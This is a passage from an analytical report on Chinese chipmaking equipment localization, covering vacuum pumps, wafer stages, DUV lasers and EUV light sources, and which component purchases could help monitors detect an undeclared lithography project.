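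Chipmakers could reach even the 70% target without buying any domestic scanners, as long as scanners made up less than 30% of their equipment spending.

Chinese toolmakers have a lower share of world sales than of the Chinese market because they sell mostly at home. CSET gives them 11% of world sales of dry-etching tools in 2024, while Lin and colleagues give them 31% of the Chinese market in 2025. In lithography, CSET found almost no Chinese gain between 2019 and 2024. It warns that its data come from self-reported company revenue, lag behind technical progress, and leave out tools a conglomerate develops only for its own use. An undeclared scanner would be left out for that last reason, so a state laboratory could run ten of them without raising China's share of world sales.

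Yole's 13.5% comes closest to what a monitor needs, because it covers the parts that go into the tools. But it was a forecast, equivalent to $391 million of sales, and it averages over every kind of chipmaking tool. Yole reported fierce Chinese price competition in vacuum isolation valves, but said optical lenses good enough for the most advanced processes were hard to find in China. The average could be the same if Chinese firms supplied half the valves and no lenses.

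### Lithography: 18% or under 5%?

Tom's Hardware lists the 18% among the association's figures and adds that most of it is in older types of machine and in packaging tools, which print the coarse wiring around finished chips. TrendForce attributes the number to Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, and reports a gain of about six percentage points since 2022. Neither outlet says whether the 18% is a share of the number of machines or of their value. Yole's figure for lithography is under 5%, consistent with the low single digits reported by Lin and colleagues.

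A gap of this size could arise if one rate counts machines and the other counts money. If Chinese buyers took 100 lithography machines in a year, 18 of them Chinese at $5 million each and 82 foreign at an average of $40 million, the Chinese share would be 18% by number but under 3% by value. A monitor could not tell from either rate whether China can make an immersion scanner's lens, because the Chinese machines could all be simple packaging machines, which do not need one.

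Another popular figure has a similar problem. State-affiliated bodies placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. This total mixes complete machines with spare parts, as Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* notes. The average order was worth about 2 million yuan, but that December Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established scanner maker, won a contract of about 110 million yuan for one fairly basic scanner. At that price the whole sum would have bought seven machines, so most orders must have been for parts or very simple equipment.

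SMEE has also made the boldest claim about lithography. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) describes the lithography technology that SMEE showed at the trade fair in March 2026 as "100 percent in-house". Staff at the stand told the outlet that the systems were in mass production. The article does not identify the model, and a photo caption uses the more careful term "in-house-developed", which describes who designed the machine, not who made its parts.

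SMEE's immersion machine reportedly uses a laser from another Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). So if the claim covers that machine, "in-house" cannot mean SMEE makes everything itself. The same article, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some prototypes that Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company, developed with SMEE's support still depend on foreign lenses and light sources. SMEE may well have designed its machines entirely itself, but it could still be buying parts abroad.

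### From a working sample to independence

A part goes through four stages before it needs nothing from abroad:

1. *Working sample*: one unit does its job on a test bench.
2. *Qualified part*: a toolmaker has run it inside a machine and accepted it.
3. *Volume supply*: the supplier can deliver as many as its customers need, at a consistent quality.
4. *Freedom from imported inputs*: the supplier can make it without foreign materials, smaller parts or production tools.

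Complete machines go through similar stages, and the gaps between them can be long. SMEE announced its 28-nanometre immersion scanner in 2023 and told visitors at the 2026 fair that it was in the final stage of validation with customers. Chinese firms have since begun to produce immersion machines in small numbers, but JP Morgan Chase analysts quoted in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* warned that making a handful of tools does not mean they are fit for high-volume manufacturing, which also requires speed and reliability over thousands of production runs.

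Commercial success depends heavily on supplying lenses in volume, but a hidden project that wants three scanners needs only three good lenses. It could pick them from 30 samples and throw the rest away. The project might therefore stop buying foreign lenses long before any Chinese firm could supply a commercial scanner maker. The only foreign purchases left to detect would then be the lens maker's own inputs, such as glass, coatings and polishing machines. Those purchases don't end until the fourth stage, but they give a weaker warning because the inputs have other uses.

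Industry-wide rates mostly reflect volume supply, because samples bring in little or no revenue. The rates can also miss replacement parts. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) reports that the Chinese toolmaker Naura developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam Research machines that Lam could no longer service. Each of these chucks may replace a foreign purchase, but the machine it is installed in still counts as American.

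A low rate can also mislead. Suppose the builder of the ten-part machine buys 20 foreign lenses before an agreement takes effect and then uses four a year. For five years its machines are only 60% domestic by value, yet it places no new orders for lenses. Buying second-hand has much the same effect. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce reports that the newspaper's sources suggested such lenses could come from China's second-hand market.

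### Who gains from a high or a low number

The association represents Chinese firms, and its 35% figure exceeded a 30% target. Chipmakers have a more direct reason to count generously. Reuters reported that those seeking state approval for new capacity must prove through tenders that at least half their equipment will be Chinese-made. Officials typically reject applications that fall short, according to the report, but are more lenient about advanced production lines. The government has not published the rule, so outsiders cannot check what counts as "Chinese-made."

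Firms selling to government bodies get a 20% price advantage in bid evaluations if their product is domestic. The buyer has to accept the supplier's declaration that it is domestic without asking for further proof, although a false declaration carries penalties. Yole's analysts worry that subsidies could lead some companies to pretend to be working on chip equipment when they have barely started.

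Low localization rates also serve some people's interests. Lin and colleagues recommend the shares of three Chinese toolmakers, and a rate that is rising but still only 21% leaves those firms plenty of room to grow. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" while arguing for national consolidation. These interests are a reason to put more trust in rates that come with a definition, though they don't make the figures false.

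Under an agreement that relied on procurement tripwires, a state with a hidden project would have an added reason not to disclose a Chinese-made lens, because it would want the other parties to keep watching for orders of foreign ones. Potkin reports that Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that leads production of the Chinese immersion machines, already has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, though fear of sanctions could explain that equally well. Monitors should still expect published localization rates to run high for ordinary tools, where approvals and subsidies depend on them, and to leave out the parts of a secret scanner entirely.

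## Vacuum pumps and wafer stages

Chinese firms already sell vacuum pumps to chip factories by the thousand. Their market for wafer stages is much smaller, because few machines need such precise ones, and their claims about stages are harder to check. Pumps have so many ordinary buyers that monitors lose little information when Chinese pumps replace foreign ones. The instruments that measure a stage's position may still be worth watching.

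### Pumping hydrogen out of an EUV machine

The standard pump in a chip factory is a dry pump, which has no oil in its pumping chamber to contaminate the wafers. In the common Roots type, pairs of rotors turn without touching, carry the gas through several chambers and push it into the open air. According to SKY Technology Development's draft prospectus, *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), dry pumps work from atmospheric pressure down to about 0.01 pascals, a ten-millionth of that pressure. The smallest gaps around the rotors are 0.03 to 0.15 millimetres wide.

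Chambers that need a higher vacuum also need a turbomolecular pump. Its blades spin tens of thousands of times a minute and knock gas molecules towards the outlet. It cannot push gas straight into the atmosphere, so its outlet usually feeds a dry pump.

An EUV machine works in a vacuum, but its operators keep a steady flow of hydrogen running through it at low pressure. Hydrogen absorbs little EUV light, and in the light source it slows the debris from the exploding tin droplets. Reactive hydrogen atoms also turn tin on the mirrors into a gas that the pumps can remove. Nearer the wafer, the flow keeps vapours from the photoresist away from the optics. The machine needs enough hydrogen to keep the mirrors clean, but too much would absorb more of the light.

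Hydrogen is hard to pump. At room temperature its molecules move at about 1,750 metres a second, nearly four times as fast as nitrogen molecules, so a turbomolecular pump's blades have less effect on them. Hydrogen also leaks back easily through the gaps in a dry pump. Because it burns, the exhaust needs equipment to dilute or destroy the gas. A pump that works well with nitrogen may therefore be inadequate for the hydrogen in an EUV machine.

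Edwards and two Japanese firms, Ebara and Kashiyama, dominate the market for dry pumps in chipmaking. Edwards also makes turbomolecular pumps, as do Pfeiffer of Germany and Shimadzu of Japan.

### Learning on etching and deposition tools

Chinese pump makers can gain experience without access to a scanner, because dry pumps serve 11 of the 15 main steps in chipmaking. SKY estimates that a fab processing 60,000 wafers a month needs about 3,500 dry pumps. *国产干泵龙头再落子，中科仪4.23亿元加码集成电路干式真空泵* (陈, 2026) gives almost the same ratio, 2,000 pumps for 35,000 wafers.

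Etching and deposition are the hardest of these jobs. Etching tools send corrosive gases into the pump, and deposition tools fill it with dust. If the pump stops, the wafers in the tool are ruined and dust may flow back into the chamber. Pump makers learn from each failure which rotor shape, coating or temperature to change. Chinese firms now build many of the tools too. CSET found that their share of the world market for dry-etching equipment rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. A Chinese pump maker can therefore develop its pumps with domestic toolmakers, who have their own reasons to want a Chinese supplier.

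SKY (中科仪), which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone furthest. It began developing dry pumps in 2001 and first supplied them in quantity to the chipmaker SMIC between 2016 and 2018. By mid-2025 it had shipped over 25,000 pumps for chipmaking. Its factories could make 10,000 dry pumps a year in 2024, and it plans to raise capacity to 26,500.

SKY puts its share of the Chinese market for chipmaking dry pumps at 12.72% in 2024, but the figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. SKY divided its sales of 663 million yuan by a market of 5.21 billion yuan, which it estimated from fab capacity, an allowance for replacing old pumps and a round price of 100,000 yuan per pump. SKY's own pumps, including cheaper ones for solar-cell factories, sold for an average of about 90,000 yuan that year. At that price, its share would be 14%. All Chinese makers together hold less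 than 20% of the market, according to broker research summarised in CFi.CN's *中科仪加码干式真空泵扩产 产业链自主可控提速* (2026), so foreign brands still supply most of it.

Reliability is the specification that matters most to a fab. SKY writes in its prospectus that its pumps match the leading foreign ones in pumping speed, energy use and lowest pressure, but still fall slightly short in working life and failure rate. Some data on this appear in a reply to questions from the Beijing Stock Exchange by SKY's auditor, RSM China (2025):

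| Period | Dry pumps sold | Free repairs | Average number under warranty | Repairs per 100 under warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,440 | 465 | 6,025 | 7.7 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 650 | 10,238 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 8,695 | 925 | 14,943 | 6.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,800 | 675 | 16,868 | 4.0 |

The figures for 2025 are no evidence of improvement, though SKY attributes the falling repair rate to steady gains in quality. The last row covers only six months, and at that pace a full year would bring about eight repairs per 100 pumps, the highest rate in the table. That doesn't prove quality fell, since SKY has been moving into dustier and more corrosive processes.

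In the same reply, SKY compares its pumps with Edwards's model by model and claims that its newest generation performs at the same level. The sales figures are stronger evidence than the company's own comparison, because chipmakers normally test a pump for three to twelve months before buying it in quantity. SKY also reports that TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel's former plant in Dalian placed small orders after testing its pumps.

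Passing a test does not guarantee large sales. Hanbell, a Shanghai firm strong in pumps for solar factories, said in its 2019 annual report that several large semiconductor companies had validated its pumps. In May 2025 it said their use in chipmaking was still small-batch, with some processes under test. This account comes from SKY, a competitor that wanted to show how hard the market is to enter, but SKY cites Hanbell's public statements.

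SKY itself has made less progress in advanced chipmaking, which it defines as 14 nanometres and below. In mid-2025 it was selling pumps in quantity only for the clean steps of those processes, such as moving wafers in and out of vacuum. A year later, 14 of its 28 advanced-process projects had passed validation and customers were testing the rest, according to CFi.CN's *中科仪干泵扩产叠加先进制程验证 国产替代加速落地* (2026), another summary of broker research.

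The analyst firm Yole Group predicted in 2024 that the price war among Chinese suppliers would spread to vacuum pumps. SKY later told the exchange that competition had lowered some of its selling prices, and its gross margin fell from 33% in 2023 to 28% in the first half of 2025.

### From factory pumps to EUV pumps

SKY lists lithography among the uses of its clean-process pumps and says they fit machines from more than 30 toolmakers, including ASML. This is weak evidence that SKY can supply pumps for an EUV machine. The ASML machines known to be in Chinese fabs are DUV scanners, which also use some vacuum, for example to hold the wafer down. The prospectus gives the pumps' speed and size but not their performance with hydrogen.

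SKY has other relevant experience. It has built vacuum equipment for particle accelerators since 1987 and supplied 18 of the 34 beamlines at the Shanghai synchrotron, which produces intense X-rays for research. Like an EUV machine, a beamline keeps precision optics in a very clean vacuum. But some of the pumps SKY makes for such work, called ion pumps, trap gas on their inner surfaces and would soon fill up in a constant flow of hydrogen. The experience is therefore more useful for building clean chambers than for pumping hydrogen out of them.

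The obvious Chinese candidate for turbomolecular pumps is KYKY, a Beijing company with the same state-owned parent as SKY. KYKY's sales to laboratories or ordinary toolmakers also would not show whether its pumps can handle the hydrogen in EUV machines.

Imported inputs are the last obstacle to full independence. SKY told the exchange that it relies on a local supply chain, and 陈 reports that the company is investing 423 million yuan, partly to make more core components itself and outsource less machining. But local suppliers may still use foreign bearings, seals or machine tools, so a local supply chain isn't necessarily free of imports. Tracking these imports would hardly help a monitor, because thousands of ordinary factories buy the same bearings and machine tools.

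### Pump orders as a warning

Of the three tests of a usable warning, localization directly weakens only necessity. Chinese pumps are still unproven at handling hydrogen well enough for a commercial EUV machine, but a hidden project could accept worse ones. If its machine had 20 pumps and each failed once every two years, there would be ten failures a year. If each failure stopped the machine for a day, the machine would lose less than 3% of its time. A commercial fab with 3,500 such pumps would have almost five failures a day. The reliability gap that keeps Chinese pumps out of some fabs would therefore inconvenience a hidden project but not stop it.

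Even foreign-brand pumps are hard to track. Edwards can manufacture in China, according to the exchange's questions to SKY, and a pump made and sold there crosses no border. Suppliers also keep spare pumps at their customers' fabs. SKY's workshops earned about 19 million yuan in 2024 from repairing other makers' pumps, so a foreign pump can stay in service for years without its maker knowing.

Chinese company filings do not fill this gap. 中科仪's *2026年半年度报告* (2026) withholds the names of important customers to protect their information and trade secrets. The earlier prospectus refers to one major Chinese toolmaker only as "Customer A". Nothing suggests that this customer builds scanners, but an outsider could not rule that out from the prospectus.

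Pumps would be poor tripwires even if monitors could see every sale. SKY's estimate implies that Chinese chip factories needed about 52,000 dry pumps in 2024, and foreign brands probably supplied at least 42,000 of them. A screening system that wrongly flags 1% of those sales would produce 420 false flags. If a hidden project bought 20 foreign pumps, and each had the 2% chance of being flagged assumed earlier, the system would produce an average of 0.4 true flags. A randomly chosen flag would then have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from the project.

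A complete EUV vacuum system would stand out more, especially if the same buyer ordered large hydrogen-rated pumps and equipment to burn off the exhaust. But some deposition tools also use large flows of hydrogen, and a careful buyer could split the order. Short of a custom system, pump orders therefore can't reliably distinguish lithography from other uses, whoever makes the pumps, so monitors lose little when a Chinese pump replaces a foreign one.

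### Moving a wafer to within a nanometre

A scanner exposes the wafer through a narrow slit of light while the mask and wafer move past it. The optics usually shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. If the wafer moves at 0.8 metres a second, a plausible speed for a modern machine, the mask moves at 3.2. The wafer then covers one nanometre in 1.25 billionths of a second, so a timing error of that length between the mask and wafer position readings would shift the pattern by a nanometre.

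A wafer moving at this speed travels 40 micrometres, or 40,000 times the allowed error, between consecutive adjustments by ASML's stage, which makes 20,000 each second. Reacting only to measured errors would be too slow, so the controller calculates in advance the force needed at each moment and uses the measurements to correct the small errors that remain.

The wafer stage's motors must stop and reverse it dozens of times for every wafer without shaking the optics. Designers let a heavy block recoil in the opposite direction to absorb the force. They also have to remove heat from the motors, because a warm stage expands. In air, the stage can float on a thin film of gas, but that gas would leak into an EUV machine's vacuum, so EUV stages use magnetic levitation instead.

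ASML's machines have two wafer stages. While the machine exposes one wafer, it maps the height and alignment of the next, and then the stages swap places. If measurement took 10 seconds and exposure 15, a machine with one stage would process 144 wafers an hour and one with two could process 240, ignoring the time for the swap. The second stage increases output but doesn't make the lines any finer, so a hidden project could leave it out and accept a slower machine.

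A lithography machine has to measure the position of its wafer stage. One method is a laser interferometer, which splits a beam, reflects part of it off a mirror on the stage and recombines the two parts. With a common red laser of 633 nanometres, the combined light goes through one bright-dark cycle each time the mirror moves 316 nanometres. To resolve a tenth of a nanometre, the electronics have to divide each cycle into more than 3,000 steps.

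Air limits the accuracy of interferometers because warm air slows light slightly less than cold air. A temperature change of a thousandth of a degree along half a metre of beam shifts the reading by about half a nanometre. Immersion machines can avoid most of this error with encoders, whose sensing heads read a fine grating from a short distance, but the grating has to be large, stable and very accurately made. Interferometers are more attractive in EUV machines, which operate in a vacuum with almost no air to disturb a long beam.

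### Chinese stages and what is known of them

VDL makes wafer stages for ASML, so a Chinese project would struggle to order the same stage from VDL without being noticed. The mask-handling module would be even harder to get because its key supplier, according to Nikkei Asia, is ASML's own team in Connecticut. A project would more likely design its own stage and buy the components that are difficult to make. Zygo and Keysight of the United States sell precision interferometers, and Heidenhain of Germany is a leading maker of encoders.

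Beijing U-Precision, which has roots in Tsinghua University, is the best-known Chinese developer of twin stages. The broadest recent claim of progress comes from the SMIC co-founder and other chip executives who called for national consolidation. According to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026), they wrote in early 2026 that China had made "breakthroughs" in twin-stage platforms but that combining them with lasers and optics remained a challenge.

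TrendForce reports no delivery numbers, accuracy figures or customers for the stages, and does not say whether their measuring heads, motors and controllers are Chinese. One working sample with a German encoder could count as a breakthrough of this kind. To judge whether U-Precision or anyone else has reached volume supply, outsiders would need figures for units sold, time under test and repairs, which SKY publishes for its pumps. The executives' campaign also gave them reason to stress both the progress and the work left to do.

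Evidence from fabs is indirect. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that a customer had kept a scanner from SMEE for a year without getting it to work properly. The fault might have been in the stage or in any other part, and the executive was repeating what the customer had said. The scanner was also an older machine than the immersion scanners that Chinese firms have since begun to produce.

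Stage makers have less chance to learn from customers than pump makers. Yole Group found that in 2025 Chinese lithography firms still focused on advanced packaging, which needs much coarser positioning. Even 100 scanners a year would need only 200 wafer stages, while SKY alone sold 8,695 pumps in 2024. Stage makers can get some practice in precise positioning by supplying inspection machines, but those stages do not have to synchronise a wafer with a mask moving at several metres a second.

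Chinese engineers can, however, study foreign stages. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign tools to see how the subsystems fit together. A project that stripped ASML's immersion scanners for parts would get two wafer stages from each scanner. It would still have to master or replace ASML's control software and make major changes to the stages so they could run in a vacuum.

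An EUV stage also needs an electrostatic chuck, because suction cannot hold a wafer down in a vacuum. Yole reported in 2024 that chucks for the most advanced processes were hard to find from Chinese suppliers. Naura's replacement chucks for etching tools are a step forward, but a scanner's chuck has to keep the wafer much flatter.

### Measuring heads as a warning

A complete foreign stage would be very specific to lithography, but a hidden project would probably never order one, for the same reasons that apply to a projection lens. Monitors would do better to watch for the stage's measuring system, if Chinese builders still import it. The main uncertainty is whether they do, and a claim about stage "platforms" does not resolve it.

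Interferometers and encoders have many lawful uses, including machine tools, wafer inspection and the machines that write masks, but few machines outside lithography need the same combination of speed and precision. With the red laser described above, a mask moving at 3.2 metres a second sends the interferometer through about ten million cycles a second, and the electronics have to follow every one while resolving a fraction of a nanometre. If a buyer also asks for parts that work in a vacuum, even fewer other uses are plausible.

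Few companies sell equipment for wafer stages, and the dual-use control lists that many exporting countries share already cover some high-precision laser measuring systems. This makes these sales more visible than pump sales, though buyers could still conceal a purchase by going through a distributor or an inspection-tool company.

Suppose foreign firms make 500 lawful sales a year of measuring systems in this class, and screening wrongly flags 1% of them, or five sales. If a hidden project places five orders, each with a 10% chance of an alert, it adds 0.5 true flags on average. About one flag in 11 would then lead to the project, compared with one in a thousand for pumps. The sales figure and the 10% are invented, but a flag on a measuring system would still be more likely to lead to the project than a flag on a pump if either number changed a lot.

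The measuring system is also easy to stockpile. Each stage can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so a machine with two wafer stages and one mask stage has at least 18 movements to measure, and three machines have at least 54. A project could buy enough measuring heads for all three machines, plus spares, before an agreement took effect and keep them in one storeroom.

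## Light sources and optics

Measuring heads last for years, but the laser in a DUV machine wears out, so the operator has to keep buying parts for it. Lenses and mirrors usually last as long as the machine. Although they are the hardest parts for Chinese firms to make, they can't serve as the last tripwire if no foreign firm will sell them to China, because monitors would have no purchases to detect.

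### The 193-nanometre laser

An immersion DUV machine uses an excimer laser, which holds a high-pressure gas, mostly neon with a little argon and fluorine, between two long electrodes. Argon doesn't normally form compounds, but a high-voltage discharge excites the gas, and argon and fluorine atoms pair up for a few billionths of a second. Each pair gives off light at 193 nanometres as it falls apart. A fan has to blow fresh gas between the electrodes before the next discharge. A modern laser fires about 6,000 times a second, so at 10 to 15 millijoules a pulse it produces 60 to 90 watts.

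This light spreads over several hundred picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) of wavelength, while an immersion scanner needs a spread of about 0.3 picometres. A lens focuses different wavelengths at different distances, and a change of one picometre can move the focus by a few hundred nanometres, enough to blur the image. Camera makers correct for this by combining different glasses, but scanner designers cannot because very few materials let 193-nanometre light through. Laser makers therefore put prisms and a grating inside the laser to select a very thin slice of the spectrum. This discards most of the light, so they use two chambers, one to make a weak, narrow-spectrum beam and one to amplify it.

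Fluorine corrodes the chambers, and every discharge wears away a little of the electrodes. If a chamber lasts 50 billion pulses, a laser that fires 6,000 times a second for eight hours a day (173 million pulses) will wear it out in about 290 days. A project that ran its scanner a tenth as much could keep the same chamber for almost eight years.

### Cymer, Gigaphoton and Beijing RSLaser

Lasers from Cymer and Gigaphoton have run in fabs for decades. The leading Chinese developer is Beijing RSLaser. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble (spelled "Habo" in some reports), bought into the company on 2 June 2021 and held 4.76% after the deal, according to Caixin Global (2021). This early stake gives Huawei little formal control, but Huawei may well matter more to RSLaser as a route to customers than as a shareholder.

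TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that RSLaser has supplied light sources for SMEE's older DUV machines. The claim that SMEE's immersion scanner also uses an RSLaser source is less well supported, because TrendForce takes it from a post on the Chinese financial site East Money. SMEE's most advanced product in regular production is a dry 90-nanometre-class scanner, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company also sells machines that use 248-nanometre light. These older machines have looser laser requirements than an immersion scanner because a dry lens collects a narrower cone of light and tolerates a wider spectrum. RSLaser therefore seems to have a qualified part for older scanners, but its immersion laser could be anything from a working sample to a qualified part.

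Tom's Hardware reports that the builders of immersion machines still import many critical components from Japan, and that delays at the suppliers have held output in 2026 to around five machines. The article does not identify the components, so it is unclear whether they include lasers from Gigaphoton, which is Japanese. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the Swiss bank UBS sees a surge in Chinese patents, particularly in light sources and laser subsystems, as a sign of technical maturity. Patents are good evidence that many people are working on a problem, but engineers can establish a laser's lifetime only by running lasers until they fail. At 6,000 pulses a second, day and night, a test of 50 billion pulses takes 96 days.

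A hidden project could tolerate a short-lived laser, as it could unreliable pumps. A chamber that lasted only 5 billion pulses would need replacing once a month if the laser ran eight hours a day. But the project could not use a laser whose spectrum was too wide for its lens, because the image would be blurred and more time would not fix it. When foreign lasers stop being necessary therefore depends mainly on when RSLaser can produce a narrow enough spectrum, and much less on when its products satisfy a commercial fab.

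Until then, replacement chambers are among the few purchases monitors could track that are both specific to lithography and recurring. But orders for hidden scanners would be hard to distinguish from the many lawful ones. Suppose Chinese fabs run 1,000 declared scanners with foreign lasers, and each needs two new chambers a year. Three undeclared scanners would add only six orders to 2,000, too few to stand out from ordinary variation between years. Inspectors could use serial numbers to check that each declared fab can show them the chambers it bought, including the worn-out ones, and compare the wear with the number of wafers the fab has exposed. Without access to the fabs, inspectors would learn little from sales records.

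### Making EUV light from tin

In an EUV source, a nozzle fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse first flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into a plasma of several hundred thousand degrees, which radiates at 13.5 nanometres. ASML's machines do this 50,000 times a second. A droplet travelling at 80 metres a second moves its own width in less than half a microsecond, so the control system has to predict where each one will be.

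A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers part of the light and focuses it through a small opening, called the intermediate focus, into the rest of the machine. Engineers normally quote a source's power there, after the losses at the collector, because that is the light the scanner can use.

ASML's main laser uses carbon dioxide gas. Fomenkov, Vaschenko and colleagues (2017), engineers at Cymer and ASML, describe it in their paper *Light sources for EUV lithography* as an oscillator followed by power amplifiers. A small laser produces a well-shaped pulse, and a chain of larger ones strengthens it. Trumpf's current version has several hundred thousand parts and weighs more than 17 tonnes, according to 王动's essay on the Chinese supply chain for EUV sources, *厚度决定速度* (2026). Trumpf supplies it to ASML under a long-term exclusive agreement.

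Gigaphoton has also made this method work. *Performance of 100-W HVM LPP-EUV source* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2015) reports on a 100-watt source that the company built with a carbon dioxide laser. *LPP-EUV light source for HVM lithography* (Saito, Ueno and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company added a solid-state laser for the first, weak pulse. 王动 writes that Gigaphoton's source goes mainly into inspection and measuring equipment. No production scanner uses it. That is probably largely because ASML owns Cymer, but it also shows that a source can reach 100 watts in a demonstration and still be far from use in a scanner.

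### How the choice of laser changes the purchases

Chinese teams are working on at least two other routes. Lin Nan of Beihang University, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads one of the teams. Lin's team replaces the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one, in which a crystal or glass amplifies the light. Solid-state lasers are more compact and waste less electricity, but their shorter wavelength produces a denser plasma that reabsorbs more of its own EUV light. Tom's Hardware reports that Lin's design converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light, and that a commercial source needs roughly 5.5%.

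The lower conversion efficiency of solid-state lasers matters much less at low power. If the collector delivers 40% of the EUV light to the intermediate focus, a 250-watt source needs a carbon dioxide laser of about 11 kilowatts at 5.5% conversion, or a solid-state laser of about 18 kilowatts at 3.42%. Very few firms could build an 18-kilowatt laser with the short, clean pulses this work requires. A 15-watt source needs a solid-state laser of only about 1.1 kilowatts, and lasers of around that power are much more common in industry and research.

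The second team, under Zhao Yongpeng at Harbin Institute of Technology, heats tin mainly with electricity. A small laser vaporizes the tin between two electrodes, and a high-voltage discharge then heats the vapour into a plasma. Asia Times reports that both teams use solid-state lasers to vaporize tin, which is consistent with this description if Harbin's laser only prepares the tin for the discharge. The electrodes in older discharge sources overheated and corroded badly. TrendForce's *Decoding China’s Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) explains that the laser does some of the initial heating and so may reduce damage to the electrodes, but that the method still has trouble matching the power and reliability of ASML's light source.

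Reports of the discharge source's power vary widely. Tom's Hardware gives about 100 watts for Harbin, a sixth of the roughly 600 that ASML's production sources deliver. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismisses China's discharge source as 15-year-old Western technology that is 20 times less powerful, which would put it nearer 30 watts. The two figures may refer to different versions of the source or to different measurement points. TechInsights also notes that only one EUV scanner ever shipped with such a source, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. That is a fair argument against the method's commercial prospects, but it could encourage a hidden project because it means a discharge source has already worked in a scanner.

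Each route would leave a different trail of orders:

| Route | Main purchase | Other users of the same item |
|---|---|---|
| High-power carbon dioxide | Short-pulse laser of ten kilowatts or more | Almost none |
| Low-power solid-state | Laser of about one kilowatt, laser crystals, pump diodes | Factories, laboratories, medical firms |
| Laser-assisted discharge | Capacitors, fast switches, electrodes, a small laser | X-ray equipment, physics laboratories, weapons research |

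Monitoring only carbon dioxide lasers would miss both of the Chinese routes in the table. Exporting countries control some fast switches and capacitors because nuclear weapons use them, so a foreign order for the discharge route might draw attention, though from people looking for nuclear weapons work rather than lithography. But China probably would not need to order these parts abroad, because it has its own pulsed-power industry and weapons laboratories.

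A particle accelerator could replace the tin plasma. Tsinghua University has proposed a source that needs a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but the proposal remains an academic project. The American start-up XLight has raised $40 million for a different accelerator design and wants a prototype by 2028, according to *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source* (van Gerven, 2025). Building one would require buying magnets and radio-frequency equipment, which physics laboratories also buy, but the building would be hard to disguise as an ordinary workshop.

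### Langdao Silex's 15-watt prototype

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex (朗道燧岩), showed an EUV source at the China International Industry Fair. Staff at the stand said that 90% of the system was domestic, that the company had developed most of the core components itself, and that the source could already be used for test exposures of chips. They put mass production three to five years away. These claims come from *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*, a report by 上观新闻, the online arm of the Shanghai newspaper Jiefang Daily. The report does not specify what the 90% measures or which parts are foreign.

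The company dates from 2024. Its founder, Wang Hao, built on research at Tsinghua University's gas discharge plasma laboratory, and its investors include a venture fund of the Shanghai developer Zhangjiang Hi-Tech and 中芯聚源, an investment firm linked to SMIC. 快科技's *重大突破！国产EUV光源样机首秀* (2026) took the following specifications from Langdao's website:

- a drive laser of 1,000 watts that fires 1,000 to 20,000 times a second
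- conversion of more than 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light
- EUV output of more than 15 watts
- continuous operation for more than 100 hours
- a plasma 60 micrometres across

They belong to a low-power model, the FlintNano LPP-OXXO. A high-power series, FlintMicro-LPP, has only passed the proof-of-principle stage. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed that the FlintNano was the machine on display.

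ASML's sources are far stronger. EconoTimes gives ASML's own figures for 2018 to 2025, and the remaining figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware and Langdao:

| Source | Status | EUV power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2018 | Volume production | 250 |
| ASML, 2022 | Prototype | 500 |
| ASML, 2025 | Demonstration | 1,000 |
| ASML, recent machines | Volume production | About 600 |
| Harbin discharge source | Research | About 100 |
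| Langdao FlintNano, 2026 | Early product | More than 15 |

ASML's production sources are thus about 40 times as powerful as Langdao's, if the two companies measure power in the same way. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that he did not know where Langdao had measured its output and that key details remained unverified.

He seems right to ask, given Langdao's own numbers. A 1,000-watt laser with 2% conversion produces 20 watts of EUV light at the plasma. If the collector delivers 40% of that, only 8 watts would reach the intermediate focus. Getting 15 watts there would require 3.75% conversion, and a company that had achieved that would be unlikely to advertise "more than 2%". The 15-watt figure seems more likely to describe the light before the collector, in which case ASML's lead is about 100 to one.

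HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian technology site, gives the source's brightness as 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle), which is hard to reconcile with the other specifications. A plasma 60 micrometres across with that brightness would send about 2 watts into the half-sphere in front of it, far less than 15. The figure may be a minimum, or Langdao may have measured it at a lower pulse rate or after the light had passed through some of the optics.

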